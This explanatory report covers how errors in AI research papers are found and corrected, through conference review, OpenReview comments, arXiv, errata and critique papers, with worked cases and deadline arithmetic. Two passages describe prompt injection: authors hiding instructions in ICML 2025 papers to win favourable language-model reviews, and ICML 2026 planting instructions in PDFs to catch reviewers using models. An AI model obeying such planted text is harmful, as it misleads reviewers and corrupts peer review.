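# How errors in AI research get corrected: conference review, OpenReview, arXiv, comment papers, blogs and the Alignment Forum

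## How a research error gets found and corrected

Papers in artificial intelligence (AI) contain mistakes. A proof may assume what it sets out to show, or an experimenter may compare a new method with an old one that nobody tuned properly. Error correction means finding such a claim, showing that it is wrong and getting other researchers to stop building on it. In most sciences, journals have a formal process for this. A critic writes to the editor, who can print a correction or retract the paper. Most research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, comes out at annual conferences instead, where the formal process is limited. Criticism reaches other researchers through a mix of channels, such as reviews, comments, papers and blog posts.

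### From a wrong claim to a correction

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, an early and influential 2020 OpenAI paper on training language models with human ratings, contains a formula that makes a good example. One of the paper's methods is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this selection shifts the output distribution from the model's original one, the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It gives the value as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

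The equality fails for a model that always writes the same answer. Choosing the better of two identical answers changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives log 2 − 1/2, about 0.19. The group had derived a loose upper bound. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, credit the correction to Beirami and colleagues, whose preprint dates from January 2024, and to Mroueh. The correction delay (the time from the publication of a wrong claim to the publication of a criticism that shows it is wrong) was therefore more than three years. During that time, several groups used the formula in their own studies. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has gone back to check whether the right calculation changes those results, and it may not.

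A correction that runs its full course goes through six steps:

1. Someone notices that a claim looks wrong.
2. They demonstrate the error, with a counterexample, a rerun of the experiment or a gap in the proof.
3. They publish the criticism.
4. The authors of the original reply.
5. Somebody outside the dispute judges whether the criticism is right. This is adjudication.
6. Later work stops relying on the claim.

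The KL formula error went through the first three stages but, as far as anyone has documented, did not reach the last. Other errors stall earlier. In 2024 a researcher named Jordan found that a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) had been compared with a badly tuned rival method. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, he said publicly that the field would not value a paper about it, and he published the finding only on Twitter.

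The authors' reply and the outside judgement matter because critics make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence meant to protect image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs, did not work as claimed. They later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Where nobody adjudicates, whoever published first has the advantage. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, the flawed paper has passed peer review and the blog post criticising it has not, so the paper's authors can deny the problem until people lose interest.

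### What the outcome can be

Some outcomes change the paper's own record. An erratum is a published notice that corrects a paper while leaving it in place. ACM (2018), a computing society whose digital library holds many conference proceedings, uses "erratum" only for the publisher's production errors and calls a notice of the authors' own mistake a corrigendum. In AI, the clearest example of a venue for errata is the ACL Anthology, the online archive of research on computer processing of language. Its guide, *Requesting Corrections* (2025), gives a changed equation as a typical reason for an erratum. Once an erratum is published, the paper's page shows that it exists.

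A retraction is a venue's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The paper normally stays readable but is marked as retracted. ACM, for example, stamps "Retracted" on every page. In 2026, the journal *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on detecting fake news a few months after publishing it, citing odd wording and irrelevant or wrong references, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

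Authors can withdraw a submission or a preprint (a paper made public before or without peer review). In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after posting 722 that described results by an internal AI model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The withdrawal was quick partly because OpenAI controlled the repository and was willing to act.

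The remaining outcomes leave the original untouched and sit somewhere else in the literature.

A refutation shows that a published claim is false. *Privacy for Free*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, proposed a way to condense a dataset so that models trained on the condensed version would protect the privacy of the people in the data. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline in statistical tests, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the theorem it was meant to prove.

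A critique challenges a claim's evidence, assumptions or scope, sometimes without disputing any reported number. The dispute over "model collapse" is an example. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues and several conference papers promoted the view that generative models will degrade quickly as they train on the output of earlier models. Critics did not dispute the experiments, but objected that the experimenters had trained each new model only on the previous model's output and discarded all the human-written data. When the critics mixed real and synthetic data, they found little or no degradation.

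In a failed replication, someone repeats the work and does not get the same result. This proves less than a refutation, because the person repeating the work may have made a mistake or the paper may have left out a detail. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into lists of numbers, is an unusual case because the paper's second author said publicly that the other author's results could not be reproduced. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, but until Raff and Farris collected the comments about the problem in 2023, readers had to piece them together from several websites.

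*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that authors who find a mistake have two bad options, a retraction that can badly damage a career or an erratum that later citers may never notice, and that hiding the mistake is therefore rational. This is a plausible account of incentives, but it leaves out an option that already exists in language research. Authors can send the ACL Anthology a revision, a corrected version that readers use in place of the old one, with a short summary of the changes and a link to the original.

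### Why no standing editor corrects a conference paper

The three most prestigious venues in machine learning are conferences: ICML, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Researchers prefer them to journals by a wide margin because review is faster and more people see the work. Many papers appear on arXiv, a free preprint server, before they are reviewed. NeurIPS treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when its reviewers consider which recent work a submission should be compared with. A wrong claim can therefore circulate and be cited before any reviewer has seen it.

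NeurIPS depends each year on a volunteer organising committee, whose job ends when the event is over. Area chairs weigh the reviews of each paper and recommend acceptance or rejection, and program chairs have the final say. A journal editor who learns of an error in a five-year-old article can still print a notice in the next issue, but the program chairs of five years ago no longer hold a position that would let them do so.

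The Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which publishes ICML's papers, devotes each volume to one event. *Volume 267*, the proceedings of ICML 2025, lists eight editors. Anybody can propose a fix to a typo in a title or abstract on the website, but changing the paper itself requires permission from the volume's editor, according to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that the largest conferences generally lack any way for authors to attach a correction. However, an author has to start the process, and the editors organised a single conference, possibly years earlier. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors must report a significant error only if they discover it before the final version appears. After that, they may choose to retract their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues found nothing in the 2025 NeurIPS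 guides for reviewers and chairs that could force authors to retract.

Even authors who want a correction can fail to get one. In *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections*, Haroz (2020) describes a paper on research methods that he and Robert Kosara published in the proceedings of a data visualisation workshop. A few months later, a colleague spotted two small, undisputed errors: a sentence that misdescribed false positives, and misplaced decimals that turned 0.01 and 0.05 into 0.1 and 0.5. The paper chairs had no precedent for a corrigendum and took a couple of months to work out whom to ask. IEEE, the engineering society that published the proceedings, then declined to issue one, saying that each conference is a "stand-alone publication" with no later issue in which to print a correction. It suggested submitting a corrected paper to another conference. Haroz pointed out that IEEE's own rules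 require a resubmitted paper to contain substantial new material, and a five-word fix would not qualify. A reader of his post soon found an erratum linked from the page of an IEEE journal article, so IEEE could link corrections to published papers but did not do so for conference papers.

Conferences have permanent bodies that deal with misconduct. Under NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), program chairs investigate a suspected offence and the Board of Directors votes on the penalty. The listed penalties include warnings, bans and reports to an employer. Retraction is not listed, though the Board may take other action as it sees fit. In 2025 ICML learned, after its decisions had gone out, that a handful of accepted papers contained hidden instructions meant to draw favourable reviews from language models. It reported the authors to its Oversight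 Committee and Board but left the papers in the programme because the conference was about a week away, according to its *Publication Ethics*. Conferences have no comparable procedure for honest error, so they have no settled response when a new type of problem appears. According to *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, computer scientists were still debating whether to retract papers with invented references or let the authors repair them after an independent analysis found at least 53 such papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025.

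Publishers of conference papers can appoint someone to handle retractions. At ACM, the permanent Director of Publications or a standing ethics committee can retract a conference paper for honest error. The ACL Anthology has a director who handles retractions with the chairs concerned, and its staff aim to process errata and revisions within four weeks. The large machine learning conferences have not created such a post.

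### Seven channels and five questions

Without an editor, criticism has seven main channels.

- Conference review comes before publication: a few researchers read the submission and an area chair weighs their reports.
- OpenReview is the website on which most large machine learning conferences run their reviewing. Depending on the venue's rules, it also publishes the reviews, and ICLR lets outside researchers add public comments while review is under way.
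- arXiv lets authors replace a preprint with a corrected version or withdraw it, and keeps the earlier versions readable.
- Some journals print comment-and-reply papers, in which a critic's short article appears with the authors' answer.
- A critique paper is a full research paper whose subject is somebody else's claim. NeurIPS 2026 has an official track for one relative of it, the reproducibility study, as NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced, but NeurIPS leaves these papers out of its own proceedings: they must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.
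- Blogs and social media let anyone publish a criticism within hours and without review. ICLR also runs a track of blog posts that authors submit for acceptance.
- The Alignment Forum and LessWrong are linked discussion sites where researchers who work on keeping AI systems safe post results and argue over them in comments. Some of that research never appears anywhere else.

These channels differ in five ways. The first is what kind of error each catches, since someone who can spot a missing comparison in an afternoon may need months to show that a result depends on a flaw in the code. The second is speed, measured by correction delay. The third is what the critic gives up in labour, career credit and the goodwill of colleagues who may later review the critic's own papers. The fourth is who judges, if anyone does. The fifth is whether the criticism is attached, meaning that a reader can see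 it on the same page as the original claim or follow a link to it from there. The ACL Anthology's notices are attached, but the comments about Doc2Vec were not.

Good evidence on these questions is scarce. Schaeffer and colleagues, who want conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, say that almost no peer-reviewed evidence exists on criticism after publication and that they rely partly on anecdote and personal experience. Many people who have written about the subject also took part in the disputes they describe. Among Schaeffer's co-authors, Gerstgrasser, Kazdan and Donoho wrote papers on the critics' side of the model-collapse argument, and Orabona disputed the novelty of an ICML 2023 prize-winning paper that the group uses as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that each anecdote probably has another side. Haroz also writes about his own paper. The dates, documents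 and quoted replies in such accounts are easy to check and mostly safe to use, but judgements about who behaved badly or whether a flaw was serious need more care. Larger counts have begun to appear. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports on a 2026 effort in which volunteers used coding agents to test the claims of accepted papers. Such a count helps show how often claims fail, but not how often anyone tells readers of the original papers.

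## Conference deadlines and what reviewers can check

Most AI papers go through conference review before they receive any other criticism. It is the only channel where someone has agreed in advance to read the paper and look for faults. Reviewers work to a fixed schedule that leaves them a few days for each paper. The same schedule delays critics who want to publish at a conference.

### One cycle, from January to July

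ICML's 2026 conference is a good example. Most of these dates come from ICML's call for papers and ICML's instructions to reviewers.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 January | Authors submit abstracts |
| 28 January | Authors submit full papers |
| 12 February to 12 March | Reviewers write their reviews |
| Mid-March to late April | Authors reply, reviewers discuss, area chairs write recommendations |
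| 30 April | Authors learn the decision |
| 6 to 11 July | The conference meets in Seoul |

Authors waited 92 days from the paper deadline to the decision, and another 67 days passed before the conference opened.

ICML received 24,661 submissions, up from 6,538 in 2023, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which all four program chairs co-wrote. (Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher, gives a conflicting figure of more than 33,000 in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, on the blog argmin.) In the main track, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, or just over five papers per reviewer and nearly four reviews per paper. ICML had aimed for five or six papers per reviewer and refused requests for a lighter load. Reviewers had four weeks, or about five days per paper, on top of a job or a degree.

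Many reviewers served because ICML required them to. At least one qualified author of each submission must review, and so must anyone with four or more submissions. To qualify, a person needs roughly the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a main author. ICML can reject the papers of reviewers who submit no reviews or very poor ones. Area chairs can also invite extra reviewers partway through, and in 2026 they invited 486. Each area chair had about 14 submissions. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026), leimao reports getting 16, substantially more than at any earlier conference.

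Once the reviews are in, authors respond to them. ICML allowed three rounds of discussion of 5,000 characters each (about 800 words), which is enough to point to a table or fix a line of a proof. ICML keeps submissions private during the discussion and by default releases only the accepted ones, along with their reviews starting this year.

### What a reviewer can find in five days

A reviewer with only a PDF can find contradictions inside the paper and mistakes in short pieces of mathematics. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from published papers that had all passed review. In an ICLR 2022 paper on robot simulation, the text gives 500 optimisation steps and a table gives 1,000. An ICLR 2018 paper describes a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million.

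A NeurIPS 2023 paper claims that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. (A matrix M is positive semidefinite if xᵀMx is never negative for any vector x.) A reviewer who suspected the claim could have disproved it in minutes with a small example. The matrix A with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the matrix B with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) are both positive semidefinite. Their product AB has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and for x = (3, −2), xᵀABx is −1.

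Appendices are harder for reviewers to check than the main text. ICML currently caps the main text at eight pages but sets no limit on appendices. It expects reviewers to read the main text in full but not necessarily the appendices, where the proofs in theoretical papers usually appear. An ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control has an error in a proof in its first appendix. The proof divides the probability of a deterministic policy, which always picks one particular action, by the probability density of a policy that picks actions uniformly. With continuous actions that ratio does not exist, because the deterministic policy puts all its probability on a single point. The mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

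Other errors aren't visible in the PDF. When an experimenter compares a new optimizer with a badly tuned rival, as in the case Jordan found, the results table looks the same as one from a fair comparison. The same is true of a bug in the evaluation code, test data that leaked into the training set, or a lucky random seed. To find these errors, someone has to get the code, run it and pay for the computing time, and five days per paper is not enough to do that by hand. Coding agents reduce the work, as in the volunteer effort Abid reports on, but those volunteers were testing papers that ICML had already accepted.

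Reviewers also miss errors that are visible in the paper. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. In a larger 2008 study in medicine, 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials with deliberate methodological errors and found 27% of the errors, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* That figure may understate the reviewers' ability, because nobody had asked them to list every error and some probably stopped at the first one bad enough to justify rejection.

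Fabricated references are about the easiest error to check, since looking one up takes about a minute. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. (Jessica's blog post, mentioned earlier, gives 53 papers.) One paper cites "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another has 15 invented references. At least three people had reviewed each paper.

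GPTZero sells a citation checker and used the analysis to promote it, so it had a reason to make the problem look large. Still, it reported invented references in only about 1% of the papers it examined, and anyone can look up the references it named. An invented reference doesn't show that a paper's results are wrong, and GPTZero did not check the results. But in these 51 papers, either nobody looked up the references or nobody acted on what they found.

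### Two committees, one paper

Which errors get noticed also depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, measured how much the choice of reviewers affects the final decision by sending about a tenth of the submissions, 166 papers, to two separate committees. Both committees accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If they had each accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so the process did better than chance. But each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

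Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and Wortman Vaughan, the program chairs in 2021, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the accepted list would again have changed with a second run. The decisions were not noticeably more arbitrary than in the first experiment, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

Neither experiment measured how well reviewers catch errors. Committees disagree about novelty and importance as well as correctness, and two committees that both miss a broken proof count as agreeing.

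### Counting the mistakes that got through

Bianchi and colleagues tried to count the errors directly by running a checker they built from OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers: 1,600 from ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR, 2022 to 2025).

The checker first uses GPT-5 to list mistakes that have a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass removes false alarms and marks a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model sorts the mistakes by type, and another step proposes fixes. The prompts exclude novelty, writing quality and experimental design from the check.

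The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and for ICLR papers from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Part of the NeurIPS rise could have come from appendices, which NeurIPS did not require authors to put in the main PDF until 2024. So the group ran the checker again on the first ten pages alone, and the average still rose.

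To measure the checker's precision (the share of flagged mistakes that are real), the researchers checked by hand all 316 flags it raised in 60 papers. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from faulty conversion of the PDF into text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong. To measure recall (the share of real mistakes that the checker finds), they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

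These figures suggest that the average paper has more mistakes than the checker flags. If 83.2% of the 4.66 flags are real, and those real ones make up 60% of all the mistakes, the average paper has about 6.5. This estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Most of the mistakes are minor. The human checkers rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, as substantive. That overstates the share in ordinary papers, because the group chose the 60 papers from those flagged for at least one potentially substantive mistake. The automated checker rated 76 as substantive, and 62 mistakes received that rating from both, so the distinction between minor and substantive mistakes is not clear-cut.

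The rising trend is a bit less certain than the count itself, because the hand check pooled papers from different years and so can't show whether the checker was equally accurate on 2021 and 2025 papers. If recent papers use more unusual notation, some of the increase could come from extra false alarms. The abstract gives 75.8% as the share of identified mistakes that the checker can fix correctly, but that figure counts only the fixes it attempted. It attempted none for 33 of the 240 mistakes in that test, so it correctly fixed about 65% of them overall.

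A common explanation for all these errors is that authors rush to meet deadlines, and Bianchi and colleagues describe authors as racing against time. TMLR has no submission deadlines, and it asks reviewers to concentrate on whether the evidence supports the claims. If deadlines caused most of the mistakes, TMLR papers should have fewer of them. The checker found 5.0 mistakes per TMLR paper in 2022–23 and 5.5 in 2025, which was between the figures for ICLR and NeurIPS in the latest year. The share of TMLR papers with a potentially substantive mistake, 36.0%, was higher than at either conference, although the ICLR sample includes older papers from years when the counts were lower.

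This is decent but not decisive evidence against a simple deadline explanation. Authors often send TMLR a paper that they first wrote for a conference, so some TMLR papers may also have been rushed. TMLR papers may also be longer, and the group ran its ten-page control only on NeurIPS.

### Reviewers with language models

A checker that costs less than 50 cents a paper is an obvious tool to offer reviewers, many of whom already use language models regardless of the rules. ICML ran a randomised experiment on those rules in 2026. Its conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

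For 16,877 papers, the authors were happy with either policy, and the organisers moved a random tenth (1,686) to the conservative one. Kim and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to decisions. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had moved and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

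In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers instead of papers and looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Reviews under the permissive policy were again slightly longer, but this time area chairs rated the two groups the same.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. To catch some of them, the organisers adapted a trick that a few authors had used on ICML the year before. They hid instructions in the PDFs for any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. This caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. Recht calls the exercise a farce and argues that more rules make reviewing more mechanical, and so easier to hand over to a machine.

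The experiment provides little evidence about how well reviewers find errors, because it did not measure whether reviews were correct. Kim and colleagues concede that a review written with a language model may look better without being more accurate. Area chairs tended to rate longer reviews higher, and in a 2022 NeurIPS experiment, evaluators preferred reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information.

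How well language models find planted errors depends heavily on the model and the type of error. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers with one planted error each. A small model built for reviewing found 27% of the errors, and a rival system running on a much larger model found 21%. GeekWeek reported that the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors in the medical trial reports from the 2008 study. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, called the comparison with humans slightly unfair because a language model won't stop looking. Methodological errors in a clinical trial also cover a narrower range than the errors in AI papers, so the 96% may not apply to AI papers.

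If every reviewer consults a similar model, though, four reviews can contain much less than four readers' worth of checking. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, the panel had the information of only about two independent judges. A standard formula for averages of correlated votes shows why a larger panel doesn't help much:

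n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent judges who would do as well. If nine judges do as well as two independent ones, ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, ninety judges would do as well as about 2.3 independent ones. Kohli did not test paper review, so these numbers can't be applied to it directly.

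The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 and found that the AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, both on the same paper and across papers. They also gave higher scores when a language model rewrote the submission. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both their points and their wording. However, that study used a language model to extract and match the points, and it does not establish that reviewers' use of language models caused the change.

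As one remedy, *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests giving an AI assessment to only one of a paper's reviewers, so that the others still review it independently. Another remedy is to give authors feedback before review. Google researchers and the program chairs tried this with a feedback tool ahead of the ICML 2026 deadline, according to ICML's blog.

### How long a critic waits

Suppose a researcher has found an error in a published paper and written a critique, and wants a conference to publish it. The average delay is

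D = G/2 + R + P

where G is the gap between submission deadlines, R is the time from the deadline to the decision, and P is the time from the decision to publication. The first term is G/2 because the critic is equally likely to finish at any point between two deadlines. The wait can be anything from zero to G, and it averages half of G.

ICML's 2026 submission deadline was 28 January and its next is 22 January 2027, 359 days later. ICML plans to announce its 2027 decisions on 3 May and open the conference on 31 July. If the opening day counts as the publication date, D for a critic who submits only to ICML is 370 days, made up of an average wait of 180 days for the deadline, 101 days from the deadline to decisions, and 89 days from decisions to the conference. A critic who finishes just before the deadline waits about six months for publication, and one who finishes the day after it waits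 about 18 months.

A critic willing to submit to any of the three big conferences waits less. If their deadlines fell four months apart, the average wait for the next one would be two months, or 61 days. If the other steps took as long as at ICML, D would be 61 + 101 + 89 = 251 days. Uneven spacing hardly changes this: gaps of three, four and five months give an average wait of 2.08 months, calculated as the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total.

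Rolling review should remove the wait for a submission deadline. TMLR takes submissions on any day and publishes each paper soon after acceptance. If its reviewers took as long as ICML's, a critique would appear in about 101 days. Even if they took twice as long, TMLR would still be faster than the three conferences together.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for conferences on computer processing of language, still has deadlines. It reviews papers in repeated cycles, each with its own deadline, and authors must then commit a reviewed paper to a conference. A critic therefore waits first for the next cycle and later for the next conference. If cycles are ten weeks apart, review takes ten weeks, conferences are four months apart and publication takes another 89 days, as at ICML, the two waits average 35 and 61 days. The total is 255 days, no shorter than at the three big conferences.

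These figures all assume that the first committee accepts the paper. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that a paper one committee would accept has only about an even chance with another. At those odds, a critic should expect one rejection on average before an acceptance. A paper rejected from ICLR can go straight to ICML, whose deadline falls after ICLR announces its decisions, but the rejection still delays it by the full time between the two deadlines.

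| Route | Waiting for deadlines | Review | Publication | Total days | With one rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML only | 180 | 101 | 89 | 370 | about 730 |
| Three conferences a year | 61 | 101 | 89 | 251 | 373 |
| ACL Rolling Review | 96 | 70 | 89 | 255 | 377 |
| TMLR | 0 | 101 | about 0 | 101 | 202 |

Only the first row's dates come from a published calendar. The others are estimates, most useful for comparing the routes.

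The formula counts time from when the critique is finished, so it leaves out the time needed to notice and demonstrate the error, which can be longer. The KL formula took more than three years to be corrected, but the correction came out as a preprint, so conference calendars caused none of that delay.

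## Public reviews and comments on OpenReview

A critic can post a comment on OpenReview as soon as it is written, whereas one who wants a conference to publish a critique can expect to wait most of a year. The comment appears on the same page as the paper. Some venues also publish their reviews there, so outsiders can check the reviewers' work as well as the authors'. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see OpenReview comments, that the comments carry little weight and that no independent expert checks them.

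### How a paper's page fills up

ICLR is the most open of the three big conferences, and a submission's page there grows in stages.

1. The authors upload the paper. Anyone can read it while reviewers are working on it, but OpenReview hides the authors' names.
2. Reviewers, who are also anonymous, send in their reviews, and ICLR makes these public when the discussion period opens.
3. The authors reply and can upload a revised paper. Reviewers can respond and change their scores, and outside researchers can add public comments.
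4. The area chair writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviews, the replies and the discussion.
5. The program chairs post the decision.

A dataset of ICLR 2025 reviews on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains the fields that reviewers fill in, including scores for presentation and contribution, a rating of their own confidence, written questions for the authors, and a flag for ethical problems. Later readers can use the confidence rating to see whether a reviewer who raised or missed a problem claimed to know the area.

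ICLR tells authors who receive a review with many false claims or invented references to send the evidence to the area chairs in a confidential message. Readers may therefore see a bad review without seeing the complaint about it.

ICLR keeps papers and their reviews online permanently, even when it rejects the paper. It rejected 8,408 papers in 2026. Authors who expect a rejection still have a reason to answer their reviewers, because anyone who looks up the paper in a search engine may find the reviews.

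At ICML, outsiders can't see a submission during the discussion, so they can't object to it before the decision. ICML releases the reviews of accepted papers, but by default it keeps rejected papers private. If an ICML reviewer finds a broken proof and the committee rejects the paper, the authors can send the same paper to another conference, whose reviewers have no public record of the objection. At ICLR the objection would stay online, where the next committee could look it up.

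Readers can also use published reviews to find out which parts of a paper nobody checked. On its 2025 review form, ICML asked reviewers which experimental designs or analyses they had checked and which parts of the supplementary material they had read. Readers of an accepted theory paper from that year may therefore be able to find out whether any reviewer read the appendix with the proofs.

### A rejection that ICLR reversed

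*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a regression problem in which some of the training data is synthetic. It shows that as little as one synthetic example in a thousand can stop larger training sets from improving the model. All three ICLR 2025 reviewers gave the paper 8 out of 10.

In December 2024 Rylan Schaeffer, the Stanford PhD student who later led the position paper on refutations, posted a public comment on the submission, with a title that began "Scientific claims require discussion & citation of intentionally-omitted contradictory prior work". The area chair then recommended rejection, but ICLR overruled the recommendation and made the paper a spotlight.

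The fullest account of the argument is *Almost rejected ICLR paper for "citation omission"*, in which a pseudonymous forum user, root (2025), summarises a Chinese news report. According to root, the area chair recommended rejection only because the submission did not cite a paper that Schaeffer's group had published at COLM 2024, a conference on language models. Schaeffer alleged that the authors had knowingly ignored the paper and borrowed ideas about method without credit. He called this academic misconduct and asked ICLR to act.

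The authors made accusations of their own. As root reports it, Dohmatob wrote on X that Schaeffer had produced the COLM paper with a language model, using *Strong Model Collapse* as the prompt. Dohmatob also said that Schaeffer had not acknowledged feedback from earlier discussions and had ignored the requirement for ethics review. Julia Kempe, another of the authors, said that Schaeffer and his collaborators had asked her group for feedback and then used it without proper credit. She also said that one of Schaeffer's co-authors had admitted that the work was rushed and of low quality. Her group argued that the COLM paper's mathematics was trivial and that its "new theorem" slightly varied a result her team had already published. Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta and New York University, as did some of the authors, took their side.

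Dohmatob's first accusation, as root describes it, does not fit the dates. The preprint of the COLM paper appeared in April 2024, months before reviewing for ICLR 2025 began. Schaeffer and colleagues posted another paper on model collapse in March 2025, arguing that researchers use the term in eight different and sometimes conflicting senses. Root may have confused the two papers.

The area chair and ICLR, both outside the dispute, disagreed about whether the omission was serious enough for rejection. The area chair thought it was, and ICLR did not. ICLR's decision settled whether the paper would appear, but root reports no ruling on either side's claims of misconduct. Schaeffer and colleagues write that his comment "demonstrated" intentional suppression, but a missing citation shows only an omission. Showing that the authors meant to hide something takes other evidence, such as messages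 in which they discussed the work and chose to leave it out.

It is also not obvious that the two groups' results contradict each other. By root's account, Kempe's group counted any significant drop in performance from synthetic data as collapse, while Schaeffer's group meant a decline that continues over repeated rounds of training. A simple calculation shows how the difference matters. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from n measurements, and a fraction p of them are synthetic and too high by an amount b. If single measurements have variance σ², the expected squared error of the estimate is

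σ²/n + p²b²

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. If σ = b = 1 and p = 1/1,000, the second term is one millionth. With 10,000 measurements, the first term is a hundred times larger, and nobody would notice the synthetic data. Going from one million to 100 million measurements would cut the error a hundredfold if the data were clean, but here it only halves the error.

Dohmatob's group can be right that more data stops helping even if Schaeffer's group is right to dispute that models get steadily worse from one generation to the next. The real analysis is much more complicated than this. Adding a paragraph to *Strong Model Collapse* that compares the two settings would have helped readers more than rejecting the paper or accepting it without that paragraph.

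The episode is mixed evidence that public comments have little influence. If root is right about the area chair's reasoning, Schaeffer's comment nearly kept a paper that every reviewer liked out of ICLR. The reversal doesn't prove that the comment was wrong. ICLR has overturned rejections before, including that of Adam, the optimizer that most deep learning researchers later used.

### Credit for an older idea

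Andreas Kirsch posted a public comment the same month, on a paper that NeurIPS had already accepted. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) presented Rho-1, a language model that learns from selected tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of all of them. It was a runner-up for the NeurIPS 2024 best paper award, according to Microsoft's *Abstracts* (2024). Kirsch titled his comment "Important Prior Work Attribution: RhoLoss and Rho-1", referring to RHO-LOSS, a 2022 method for choosing training data that he co-invented.

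Both methods use the same basic quantity. A model's loss on a piece of data measures how badly the model predicts it, and the methods calculate

score = loss under the model in training − loss under a reference model

and train on the data with the highest scores. Suppose a token is random noise, and both models have a loss of 8 on it. The score is 0, so the method skips it. A token that the model already predicts well might have a loss of 0.1 under both, which also gives 0. But if the model in training has a loss of 3 and the reference model has a loss of 1, the score is 2. The reference model's low loss shows that the token is predictable, so the model in training still has something to learn from it.

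On the Hugging Face page for the *Rho-1* preprint, one of the RHO-LOSS inventors also asked for a citation and called the two losses equivalent. Anyone can check that claim by comparing the formulas, but how much credit RHO-LOSS deserves is a matter of judgement. RHO-LOSS picks whole training examples, whereas Lin and colleagues set out to change the standard practice of training a language model on every token. Applying a known formula to a different unit and at a much larger scale can give a new and useful result. A reader could think both that the result deserved its prize and that the earlier method deserved a prominent mention.

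Kirsch posted the comment months after NeurIPS had accepted the paper, so it could not affect that decision. Readers would see it only if they opened the paper's OpenReview page, not the copy in the conference proceedings.

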